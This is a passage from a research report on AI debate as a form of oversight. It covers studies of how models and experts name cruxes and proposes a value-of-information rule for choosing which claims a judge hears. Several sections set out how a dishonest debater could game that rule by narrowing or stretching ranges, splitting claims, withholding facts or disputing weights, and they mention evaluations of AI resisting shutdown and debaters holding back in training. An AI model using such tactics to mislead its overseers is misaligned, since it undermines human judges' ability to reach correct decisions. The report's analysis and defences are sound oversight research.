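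The scores rose with general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90, though eight models are a small sample. Dai and colleagues also gave three other models each crux along with its answer and asked them to forecast the original question. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, their average Brier score, a measure of squared error, improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although they scored almost as well. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about announcements or statements of intent, which moved the market but were weaker evidence of the eventual outcome.

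Small differences in wording mattered a lot. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police announced two arrests, the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43, and Opus's question scored 0.135. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002. Among pairs of closely similar cruxes that both named a number, 84% named different numbers and 24% got opposite answers.

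Unlike a forecaster, a debate judge has a way to choose which number to ask about. For the flood risk, the switchover point is 0.3125, so "Is the chance above 0.3125?" is a better claim to debate than "Is the chance 0.6?" A judge could reject Alice's figure of 0.6 and still believe that the town should build.

The method scores a crux by how the market price moved when the crux resolved, so a careless question can score as well as a careful one. One market was on whether the K-pop group NewJeans, then in a contract dispute, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's question was whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting group activities. Llama-3.3-70B's was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Both questions resolved when the group announced its return, and both scored 0.502. A sensible question can also score poorly. About 64% of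 the cruxes resolved as "no" because the event never took place within the period, and at that point there was often no reason for the price to move.

Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that other news can move a price at the same time. They could not test the newest models, which might have learned the outcomes in training. A market supplies the outcome without anyone having to argue for it, but a debate judge needs claims that the debaters can support with evidence now.

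### Cruxes named before and after reasoning

Reber and colleagues also tested whether a language model can name the cruxes in its own reasoning before it starts reasoning. They had a model forecast 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as elections and bankruptcies. It forecast each game nine times and each event about thirty times, always before the outcome was known.

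They then made three lists of cruxes for each question. For the list that took the least work, they asked a model in advance which facts the forecasts would disagree on. For the next, they picked one finished forecast and extracted the facts its conclusion depended on. For the list that took the most work, they compared the forecasts two at a time and extracted the factual questions on which each pair disagreed.

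To compare two lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. Many cruxes end up alone in a group, which keeps this share low even when the two lists are equally good. They therefore also recalculated the share after shuffling the labels that showed which list each crux came from, keeping the groups the same.

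| List compared with the cruxes from many forecasts | Shared groups | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Overlap for the cruxes the model named in advance was below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. This doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing, because its advance list came from a different pool than the shuffled lists. Those lists include the cruxes that came from comparing forecasts, so the shuffled figure is the overlap to expect from two lists drawn from the same pool.

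One crux the model named before a game was whether free throws would be decisive, while one found by comparing its forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Some of the gap therefore comes from vagueness. About 32% of the cruxes named in advance for basketball stated a particular value, compared with 91% of those found by comparing forecasts. When Reber and colleagues asked the model to be equally specific, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The share of matching groups stayed at about 17%.

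Reading a single forecast to find cruxes worked better than asking for them in advance. On Metaculus, the resulting list was statistically indistinguishable from a random sample of the full list from many forecasts. In basketball, it covered 28.6% of the full list, compared with 37.8% for a random sample of the same size.

The most thorough method is inexpensive. For one basketball game, at discounted prices, naming the cruxes in advance cost about 1.2 cents, extracting them from a single forecast cost about 0.13 cents, and making all 36 comparisons cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, not counting the forecasts themselves. Deciding which cruxes matched could have taken far more computation, but Reber and colleagues used a small model that scores pairs of texts, which took 6.4 hours of GPU time instead of an estimated 550 for a larger model acting as judge. Deciding when to stop is a bigger worry.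 Nine forecasts of a basketball game yielded 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still growing steadily. On Metaculus it seemed to level off at about five.

Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require the method with many forecasts. Their evidence supports this for learning what a model's conclusion depends on, but not for choosing which claims to debate, because a crux of the model's reasoning may not be a crux of the decision.

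In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts predicted the same winner. Comparing them still produced cruxes, since two forecasts can predict the same winner but different numbers of turnovers. Some disagreements arose because each basketball forecast drew on one of three scouting reports about each team, so two forecasts could differ over a fact that only one report mentioned. These disagreements don't need a debate, because anyone can look up a fact such as how many turnovers Iowa State forced in March.

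The method can also miss a claim that matters a great deal. Suppose a model analyses the flood barrier nine times and always puts the chance of a flood at 0.4, but puts the wetland lost at 20 hectares in some analyses and 80 in others. Comparing the analyses would flag the wetland loss, which is worth nothing to settle if a hectare is valued at $100,000, and miss the flood risk, which is worth $4.5 million to settle. The agreement on flood risk is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because all nine analyses come from the same training.

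Reber and colleagues' comparison counts every crux equally, so it can't distinguish a missing crux that would have changed the forecast from one that would hardly have moved it. They leave weighting by the value of information to future work. Until someone does that, the cruxes that a model names in advance might be fewer and vaguer but still include the ones that matter most. An analyst could test whether a crux matters by giving the model each possible answer to it and seeing whether the model's recommendation changes.

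### Asking experts

People know things that a model's forecasts might all get wrong, and interviewers can ask about them. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Twenty-one were experts on AI or on risks to humanity's survival, and three were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Each estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions whose answers could later be checked.

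Eight forecasters, seven of them officially designated superforecasters, estimated how likely each question was to resolve as "yes" and how each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The researchers scored each question by its expected effect on the forecasters' beliefs, so a question scored low if it was about an event that would change their minds completely but almost certainly wouldn't happen. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of being told whether extinction will happen.

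Then they compared 13 of the new questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best new question, about large numbers of deaths caused by AI and a poor response to them, scored 6.34%. The best popular one, about whether efforts to align a superintelligent AI would succeed, scored 0.28%.

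The popular questions were easy to beat, however, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these for how informative they were about extinction. The method is also slow and expensive. The institute suggests writing only one or two questions per interview and perhaps using language models to draft them. CruxBench gives some reason for caution about using models, because 86% to 95% of the questions they wrote could be resolved, but few were informative. The two studies score questions differently, so nobody yet knows how a model's questions would compare with the experts'.

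The interviews also showed that people can agree that a question matters but disagree about whether a given answer should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. One of the most informative questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. On average, the experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if this happened. A reader, Will Aldred, objected that such a warning might alarm governments into acting and so make extinction less likely. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question of this kind, and that in another of its studies, people worried about AI said that warnings involving many deaths or great damage would lower their estimate of the risk. Debating whether a warning will occur doesn't help a judge who can't tell what to conclude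 from it.

### How much the best cruxes explain

For the other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited two groups in April and May 2023. One group was 11 people, nine of them superforecasters, who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other was 11 experts who were concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

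The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was "ARC Evals", named after the organisation now called METR. The question was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as resisting attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that settling it would narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

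The groups disagreed about longer-term questions, such as when AI would far surpass people at everything and how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Debaters would struggle to break these differences into subclaims that a judge could check. They would also have nothing to argue about in one of the most informative cruxes for both groups, which was whether the group's own peers would change their minds.

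Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which would help someone compiling a list of claims even though nobody had been persuaded.

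A crux that explains little of a disagreement can still be useful to one person. At least half of the institute's participants in each group found a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The crux could change her mind about a precaution she would support only if the risk were above 10%, but not if her cutoff were 1%.

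One sceptic applied the same reasoning to the whole dispute and saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high.

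## A recursion rule built on value of information, and how debaters could exploit it

No published protocol for AI debate appears to choose its subclaims by value of information, and nobody seems to have tested such a rule. A few projects come close. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a protocol in which two expert models that disagree about an answer look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each round, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time under this protocol and 49.2% after a standard debate. But the models don't rank cruxes by how much they matter, and Jiang and colleagues assume that neither model is trying to deceive. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) describes a system that finds conflicting claims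 in several samples of a model's reasoning. A verifier checks at most the first three conflicts, so it would miss a decisive conflict that came fourth.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured what single facts are worth to a decision. Tang and colleagues wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling door-to-door rides, and hid some of the facts from a language model agent, which could learn them only by asking. For each hidden fact, a solver calculated how much the agent stood to lose by not knowing it. Facts that changed the best plan were paired with "twins" that sounded just as important but didn't change it. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing the two. A debate judge who chose claims by instinct might do no better.

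### The rule

The tools of decision analysis can be combined into a rule for choosing which subclaims to debate. This version was constructed for this report, and its flood barrier figures illustrate the rule but do not test it.

1. The decision-maker fixes the options and the value weights.
2. Each debater lists the factual claims that bear on the choice, with a range of possible values for each.
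3. The judge, or a separate estimator, gives a joint distribution for the claims, meaning a probability for every combination of answers.
4. The judge sets aside any group of claims that can't change the choice. She tests a group by holding every other claim at its current average and letting the group take any values within the widest ranges that either debater has stated. If no combination makes another option better, she sets the group aside for this round.
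5. For each remaining claim, she calculates the EVSI of a debate and subtracts its cost.
6. The debaters argue the claim with the highest net value. If it is too large for her to rule on, a debater breaks it into subclaims, which join the list, and she returns to step 3.
7. After the verdict she updates her probabilities and returns to step 4, where claims she had set aside can come back.
8. She stops when the claims still open are jointly worth less than it would cost to debate them.

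Step 4 tests whole groups because a claim can be worth nothing alone and still matter in combination with others. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that knew only the written records. An agent that knew every other hidden fact could lose 14% by not knowing the limit. Not knowing one vehicle's return deadline had the opposite pattern, with a possible loss of 35% for the first agent and less than 1% for the second.

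Step 8 is easy to apply when settling every open claim for certain would be worth less than the resources one debate uses. The limit Hay and colleagues proved on the length of the best plan is then less than one debate, so the judge should stop. Otherwise, she also has to check pairs or short sequences of debates, because these may be worth the resources they use even when no single debate is.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete for decisions made over several steps, even if the decision-maker never forgets anything. No known method solves all such problems quickly. For a long list of claims, the judge would have to estimate the values by simulation and test only a few promising groups of claims.

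### One pass through the flood barrier

Suppose a debate costs $500,000, verdicts are right 80% of the time, and the council values a hectare at $100,000. The judge thinks Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right in each dispute. She won't hear the same claim twice, because a second judge would probably fall for the same arguments.

She starts with the barrier's effectiveness and the wetland. With the flood risk at its average of 0.4, the worst combination for Alice is a barrier that prevents 70% of the damage and destroys 80 hectares. Building is then worth 28 − 20 − 8 = 0, which ties with not building, so she sets both claims aside. A debate about the flood risk has an EVSI of $1.3 million and a net value of $800,000, so she hears it.

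| Verdict on the flood risk | New average for p | Building is worth, $ million | What e and H could still change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.52 | +16.6 | Nothing: building is worth at least +8.4 | Build |
| Bob | 0.28 | −2.6 | If Alice is right on both, building is worth +3.2 | Don't build |

If Alice wins the first debate, nothing is left to debate. After a verdict for Bob, the other two claims are worth considering again, because settling both for certain would be worth $800,000. But two debates with an accuracy of 80% would be worth only $220,000, since the judge would still be unsure even if Alice won both. Debating the wetland first, and the barrier's effectiveness only if Alice wins, would cost $750,000 on average, so the judge stops in this case too, after one of three possible debates.

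### Whose probabilities count

Alice is certain that the flood risk is 0.6, which by her own figures makes building worth $32 million. She considers no other value possible, so she expects no debate about the risk to change her decision, and her EVPPI for it is zero. Bob is certain that the risk is 0.2, so his EVPPI is zero too. A rule that used the debaters' own probabilities would therefore discard the one dispute that decides the case.

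The probabilities therefore have to come from the judge or from an estimator who takes neither side, and a mistake in them can misdirect the debate. Suppose the estimator thinks Bob has a 30% chance of being right about the flood risk, when the evidence supports even odds. Building then seems to be worth $13.4 million and a debate with 80% accuracy seems to be worth nothing, so the judge stops before hearing any arguments. The town loses the $800,000 net value of the debate it should have had. In a recursive debate, a mistake near the top does the most harm, because a judge who drops a claim also drops every subclaim beneath it.

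Language models could supply the estimates, but the methods are rough. Dong and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities, then show it an invented answer to a question and ask again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model score in words how well each guess about the user fits the conversation. They avoid the numerical probabilities that a model attaches to its text because typos and text length can change them. They also found that general-purpose reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications the more effort they put into reasoning, so telling a model to think harder does not replace calculating what an answer is worth.

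The judge can at least check that the estimates are consistent. Dai and colleagues rely on the law of total probability, which requires the belief before a question resolves to equal the average of the beliefs after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose the estimator gives Bob a 50% chance now and predicts 90% after a verdict for Bob and 40% after a verdict for Alice, with both verdicts equally likely. The average is 65%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

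Prover-estimator debate already has a debater whose job is to estimate probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can learn good estimates by playing repeatedly against copies of Alice and adjusting his probabilities whenever she would have spotted an error, until, averaged over many questions, she can't tell them from the truth. For three disputes, the factor that drives the amount of computation is 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536, which is manageable. But he is also Alice's opponent. If his probabilities determined both the topic and his reward, he could end a debate he was losing by changing a single probability. The value-of-information rule should instead use estimates from a third system that is rewarded only for accuracy.

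Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by not using probabilities for the disputed fact. Their measure is minimax regret, the loss that could still result from the safest plan. If the town builds and Bob is right about the flood risk, it loses $9 million. If it doesn't build and Alice is right, it gives up $23 million. Building is the safer choice, so the regret for this claim is $9 million. The regret for each of the other two claims is zero. At even odds, each claim's regret is twice its EVPPI, so the two measures rank the disputes identically. The measures diverge when the odds are lopsided. If Bob has only a 1% chance of being right, the regret is still $9 million but the EVPPI is $90,000. Ranking by regret protects the judge from a bad estimator, but it means spending time on remote possibilities.

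### Narrowing a range

Debaters who know how the judge picks claims will argue with that in mind. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study the related problem of how to declare a winner. They treat the debaters as players whose available arguments depend on the truth, and look for a rule that leads to the right choice. Debaters may use the tactics described in *Writeup*, a progress report on debates about physics problems. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument. The researchers responded by having the debaters choose one claim to pursue in each round. Under the value-of-information rule, the judge makes that choice, but it depends on ranges that the debaters supply.

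Alice could exploit this rule by conceding that the chance of a severe flood is between 0.35 and 0.45, below her original figure of 0.6. If the judge accepts this range, building is worth $3 million at one end and $11 million at the other. The town would build either way, so settling the flood risk alone is worth nothing. Across all three disputes, building would lose money only if the risk were 0.35 and Bob were right about both other claims. That has a one in eight chance and would cost $3.5 million, so settling all three claims is worth about $440,000, less than the cost of a single debate. The judge therefore hears no debate and the town builds. Nobody has examined the flood risk, and if it is really 0.2, the town can expect to lose $9 million.

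The defence is to use the widest range either side states. Bob still says 0.2, which is below the switchover point of 0.3125, so the judge can't set the flood risk aside. At even odds between 0.2 and 0.45, building is worth only $1 million, and the EVPPI of the flood risk returns to $4.5 million.

This defence lets either debater keep any claim on the list by naming an extreme figure. It also fails when both debaters have the same narrow belief, which is likely if they are copies of one model. The judge could ask a person or a differently trained model for a third range, but that takes more time.

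### Stretching a range

Bob can exploit the widest-range defence by claiming that the barrier would destroy 150 hectares of wetland instead of 80. Building is worth $10 million if the loss is 20 hectares and −$3 million if it is 150. If the judge gives those two figures even odds, settling the wetland dispute is worth $1.5 million, whereas it was worth nothing when Bob claimed 80.

Whether this draws the judge's time depends on how accurately she can rule on each claim. The higher wetland figure also brings the town closer to indifference, which raises the EVPPI of the flood risk to $6.25 million. If she rules correctly on both claims 80% of the time, the flood debate is worth about $3 million and the wetland debate $200,000, so the flood debate comes first and Bob has gained nothing. But if she is right 65% of the time about the flood risk and 95% of the time about the wetland, which she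 can see on a map, the flood debate is worth $650,000 and the wetland debate $1.2 million, so the wetland debate comes first.

Bob might even win it with a wrong figure. Suppose the true figure is 90 hectares, so building the barrier is better by $3 million. A judge who asks whose figure is closer will rule for Bob, because 90 is 60 away from his 150 and 70 away from 20. If she then adopts his figure, the town will abandon the barrier.

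Two changes help. First, the judge can use the stated ranges only to decide which claims stay on the list, then rank those claims using the estimator's probabilities. If the estimator gives the 150-hectare figure a 10% chance, settling it is worth $300,000, which is less than the cost of a debate. The debate would be worth holding only if that chance were at least one in six. Second, the judge can ask whether the barrier would destroy more than 120 hectares, the switchover point, instead of asking about the rival figures. If the true figure is 90, the answer is no, and Bob's exaggeration has no effect.

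Both changes have drawbacks. An estimator may wrongly dismiss an extreme figure. If the barrier would in fact destroy 150 hectares, for example, the town builds at a loss of $3 million. The switchover point also moves whenever a verdict changes the other averages, so the judge may have to rephrase a question that the debaters have already prepared for.

### Splitting a claim

Alice could also break the flood risk into pieces that are each too small to be worth a debate. Suppose her figure of 0.6 is right only if 20 independent conditions all hold, and each has a 96.6% chance of holding, so there is an even chance that all of them do. If any condition fails, Bob is right and the town saves $9 million by not building. Settling all 20 conditions together is therefore worth $4.5 million, but settling one is worth only 0.034 × 9, or about $310,000, which is less than a debate costs. Debating them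 one after another is never worthwhile either, because each further debate has the same 3.4% chance of finding a failure.

The judge should therefore value a claim before anyone splits it, and remember that value when she assesses the pieces. If the whole is worth debating but none of the pieces is, she can ask for another breakdown. Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity would be stricter. A claim that needs all 20 of its subclaims has a ρ of 20, so under a limit of 4 Alice would lose at once, but unfortunately so would an honest debater whose argument really needs 20 conditions.

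### Leaving a claim out

The calculation gives no value to settling a claim that neither debater lists, however much settling it would be worth to the town. Suppose only Alice has read an engineer's report that gives a 50% chance of the barrier costing $35 million instead of $20 million. She doesn't mention it, and Bob doesn't know to ask. Given the report, building would be worth −$0.5 million on average, and settling the cost would be worth $3.5 million.

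Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that paying for information by its apparent value can encourage this kind of silence. In their example, a buyer initially gives an event a 10% chance of happening, and a seller knows two relevant facts. The first alone would raise the forecast to 40%, but both together would raise it to only 20%. On a logarithmic score, the buyer would estimate that the first fact improves the forecast by about 0.45 bits and that both together improve it by 0.06 bits. The seller therefore earns more by withholding the second fact. A debater rewarded for moving the judge's choice would have the same incentive.

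People can also leave out facts without trying to hide them. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person who knows the hidden facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies did not mention the fact that would have corrected it.

Researchers' methods for listing cruxes can miss omissions too. One of Reber and colleagues' prompts has a model break two arguments into numbered claims, including unstated assumptions. The model then labels each pair of claims as matching or contradictory, and marks any claim that appears in only one argument as unique. The cruxes come from the contradictions, so if Bob had heard a rumour about the cost and Alice said nothing about it, his claim would count as unique and drop out. A judge worried about omissions should start with the unique claims.

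She could also use the same list of questions in every case. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes audits that occur with a set probability and check a fixed number of claim types, drawn at random from a list made before any proposal. A proposer can't escape such an audit by saying nothing about a topic. A town might keep a list of ten questions for any large project, including its final cost, its upkeep and its effects downstream, and debate one of them in every fifth session.

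That would cost $100,000 a session on average, but the chance of asking about the one thing Alice left out would be only 2%. To deter her, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least 49 times what she gains by leaving it out. A fixed list would also miss whatever is unusual about the project.

### Disputing the weights

Debaters may try to change which facts matter by arguing over the value of a hectare. If Bob persuades the council to value a hectare at $700,000, no single finding would make the barrier worth building, and no series of debates with 80% accuracy would be worth its cost. The judge would hear no debates, and the town wouldn't build. A debater who wanted to exhaust the judge would argue for $240,000, the value at which settling each dispute is worth the most.

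The simplest defence is for the council to fix the weights before it sees the list of claims, and to rule out any argument about them during the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* similarly excludes questions that involve value judgements from the system's remit. The drawback is that the council commits itself before learning what the weight implies. It could instead name a low and a high weight, and the judge could keep any claim that matters at either. With weights of $100,000 and $300,000, she would have to keep all three disputes.

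### Challenges, audits and a minimum sampling rate

The other defences don't depend on which trick a debater has used. The judge could let each debater challenge her when she drops a claim. To discourage frivolous challenges, she could deduct part of the debater's score for each one. Barnes and Christiano similarly made a debater give up part of the score to choose the next branch. If the deduction is a tenth of the reward for winning, Bob should challenge only when a hearing would raise his chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

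A challenge is a debate about whether to hold a debate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh address a similar regress in buying information, where further facts could improve the decision about whether to buy a fact. They stop the regress at a fixed depth and let the buyer keep everything learned on the way. In their example, a diner chooses among raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the diner uses the fact about boiling only to decide whether to buy the fact about toxicity, and then forgets it, she will choose rice instead of boiled legumes, the best meal. A judge should likewise use whatever she learns from a challenge when making the final decision, even if she rejects the challenge. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also adapt their approach to training AI systems, but say that this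 version is still imperfect.

Challenges help only if a debater knows which dropped claim matters. In an obfuscated argument nobody knows, so some of the checking has to be random. The judge can follow the value-of-information rule in most sessions and use Li and colleagues' lottery in the rest. The lottery gives each subclaim a chance of selection based on how its failure could overturn the argument. At $100,000 a hectare it always picks the flood risk, because Bob's figure of 0.2 is enough to defeat Alice's case. If the judge uses the lottery in one session in five, Alice can't reduce the chance of a debate on the flood risk below 20%, however much she narrows her range.

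In a recursive debate, the judge should choose between the two methods once, at the start. Suppose ρ = 4 and the debate has five levels. If she uses the lottery at every level in one debate out of ten, the guaranteed rate of catching a false claim falls from one in 1,024 to one in 10,240, and 90% reliability takes about 23,600 debates instead of 2,400. If she instead chooses at random again at each level, with a one in ten chance of using the lottery each time, the guaranteed rate falls to 1 in 40⁵, or about one in 102 million.

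### Average gains and worst cases

The trade-off is clearest when a hectare is valued at $300,000, because the two methods then choose differently. At an accuracy of 80%, a debate on the flood risk is worth $3.3 million, one on the wetland is worth $1.2 million, and one on the barrier's effectiveness is worth nothing. Alice's case fails if her figure for the flood risk is false, or if her figures for the other two are both false. The last column gives the chance that the judge examines at least one of the false figures in the worse of those two situations.

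| How the judge chooses one debate | Chance of debating p, e, H | Average value, $ million | Worst-case chance of examining a false figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3.30 | 0% |
| Value of information, with the lottery in one session in five | 90%, 5%, 5% | 3.03 | 10% |
| Lottery only | 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.95 | 50% |
| Equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.50 | 33% |

Using the lottery in one session in five costs $270,000 a session, about 8% of the value, and means Alice can no longer be sure of getting away with two particular lies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much those lies would cost the town. If she is right about the flood risk and wrong about the other two claims, the town loses $2 million by building, far less than it would lose if she were wrong about the flood risk.

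The third column is only as good as the judge's probabilities, which the last column doesn't use. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) analyses the optimistic case, in which nobody is trying to deceive. A community inspects many records quickly and verifies a few thoroughly. Informative inspection can greatly reduce the verification needed to reach a given level of knowledge. If inspection is useless, halving the share of valuable records roughly doubles the number the community has to verify. Estimating the value of each claim is a form of quick inspection, and a debater who can manipulate the estimates can make it useless, or worse than useless.

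Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, one of them is false and decisive, and the judge can check five. Checking five at random finds the false claim 5% of the time. A ranking that puts it in the top five 60% of the time is twelve times as good. But if Alice can see how the ranking works and hide the false claim near the bottom, a judge who checks the top five never finds it. Checking the top four and one of the other 96 at random finds it about 1% of the time, which is still worse than checking five at random.

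Unlike the lottery, the value-of-information rule has no guarantee that holds for every question. It makes most sense for many small decisions, where good choices on average make up for an occasional deception. The safety case sketch calls such settings "low-stakes", meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage. A judge ruling on a flood barrier that a town will build once should therefore use the lottery more often than one who rules on a thousand drainage repairs a year.

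### A test of the rule

To test the rule, researchers would need decisions whose best option they already know, and Tang and colleagues show how to make them. An experimenter could write several hundred problems like the flood barrier, each with a dozen disputed facts, and set the true values of those facts. A solver would find the best option and the value of knowing each fact. The experimenter would pair each fact that mattered to the decision with a similar one that didn't. Two AI debaters would then argue for different options, using documents too long for the judge to read.

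The experiment would compare five ways of choosing what to debate: the opponent's choice, a random draw, Li and colleagues' lottery, the value-of-information rule, and that rule with the lottery used in one session in five. Every judge would read the same amount of text, including what she reads to estimate probabilities and hear challenges. Otherwise the value-of-information rule would get extra judging time. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* uses similar controls on a small scale. A weak judge classifies an image from 4 of its 36 cells, every protocol has the same budget for selecting cells, and the judges train on the kind of evidence their protocol produces. Judges in the larger experiment should also train separately for each method, because a judge used to opponents exposing errors might misread a debate about a claim the rule had chosen.

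The main measure should be how much net benefit the town loses compared with the best option. Accuracy on the debated claims would be misleading, since a judge could rule correctly on many twins and still make the wrong choice. The share of time the judge spends on twins would show directly whether a method finds the claims that matter.

Several baselines would help explain the results. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a judge working alone, a judge who saw only the proposed answer, a judge who heard a single consultant, and a judge who read only the critic's opening. Any method should beat a judge working alone, or the debates aren't worth holding. Another condition should give the judge every true fact, which would show how many of her mistakes come from poor reasoning. Running the value-of-information rule with the probabilities from which the experimenter drew the facts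 would show whether poor results come from the rule itself or from the estimates it uses.

The experiment should have two phases. In the first, the debaters wouldn't know how the judge chooses claims. In the second, they would train against each selection method until they stopped improving. To check whether debaters are holding back during training, the safety case sketch suggests keeping Alice's strategy fixed and seeing whether further training for Bob reduces her reward. The same approach would work here, with the judge and one debater fixed while the other learned to exploit the ranges, splits and omissions. Scripted versions of each attack would show which ones do the damage.

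Any simulated witnesses should resemble real people. The default simulated user in Tang and colleagues' study left out the correcting fact in only 7% of its replies, compared with 43% for people, so an experiment that relied on it would underestimate how often people omit such facts.

The experiment is a realistic size. If judges chose the wrong option 30% of the time after random draws and 20% of the time under the value-of-information rule, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 290 debates per method. Testing five methods in two phases would take about 2,900 debates, or fewer if every method used the same problems.

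The value-of-information rule should do best in the first phase if the estimator is reasonably accurate, but its performance should drop more than the lottery's in the second. If the rule fails to beat the opponent's choice even with honest debaters and the correct probabilities, a competent opponent already picks the claims that matter, and the extra calculation isn't worth the judge's time.
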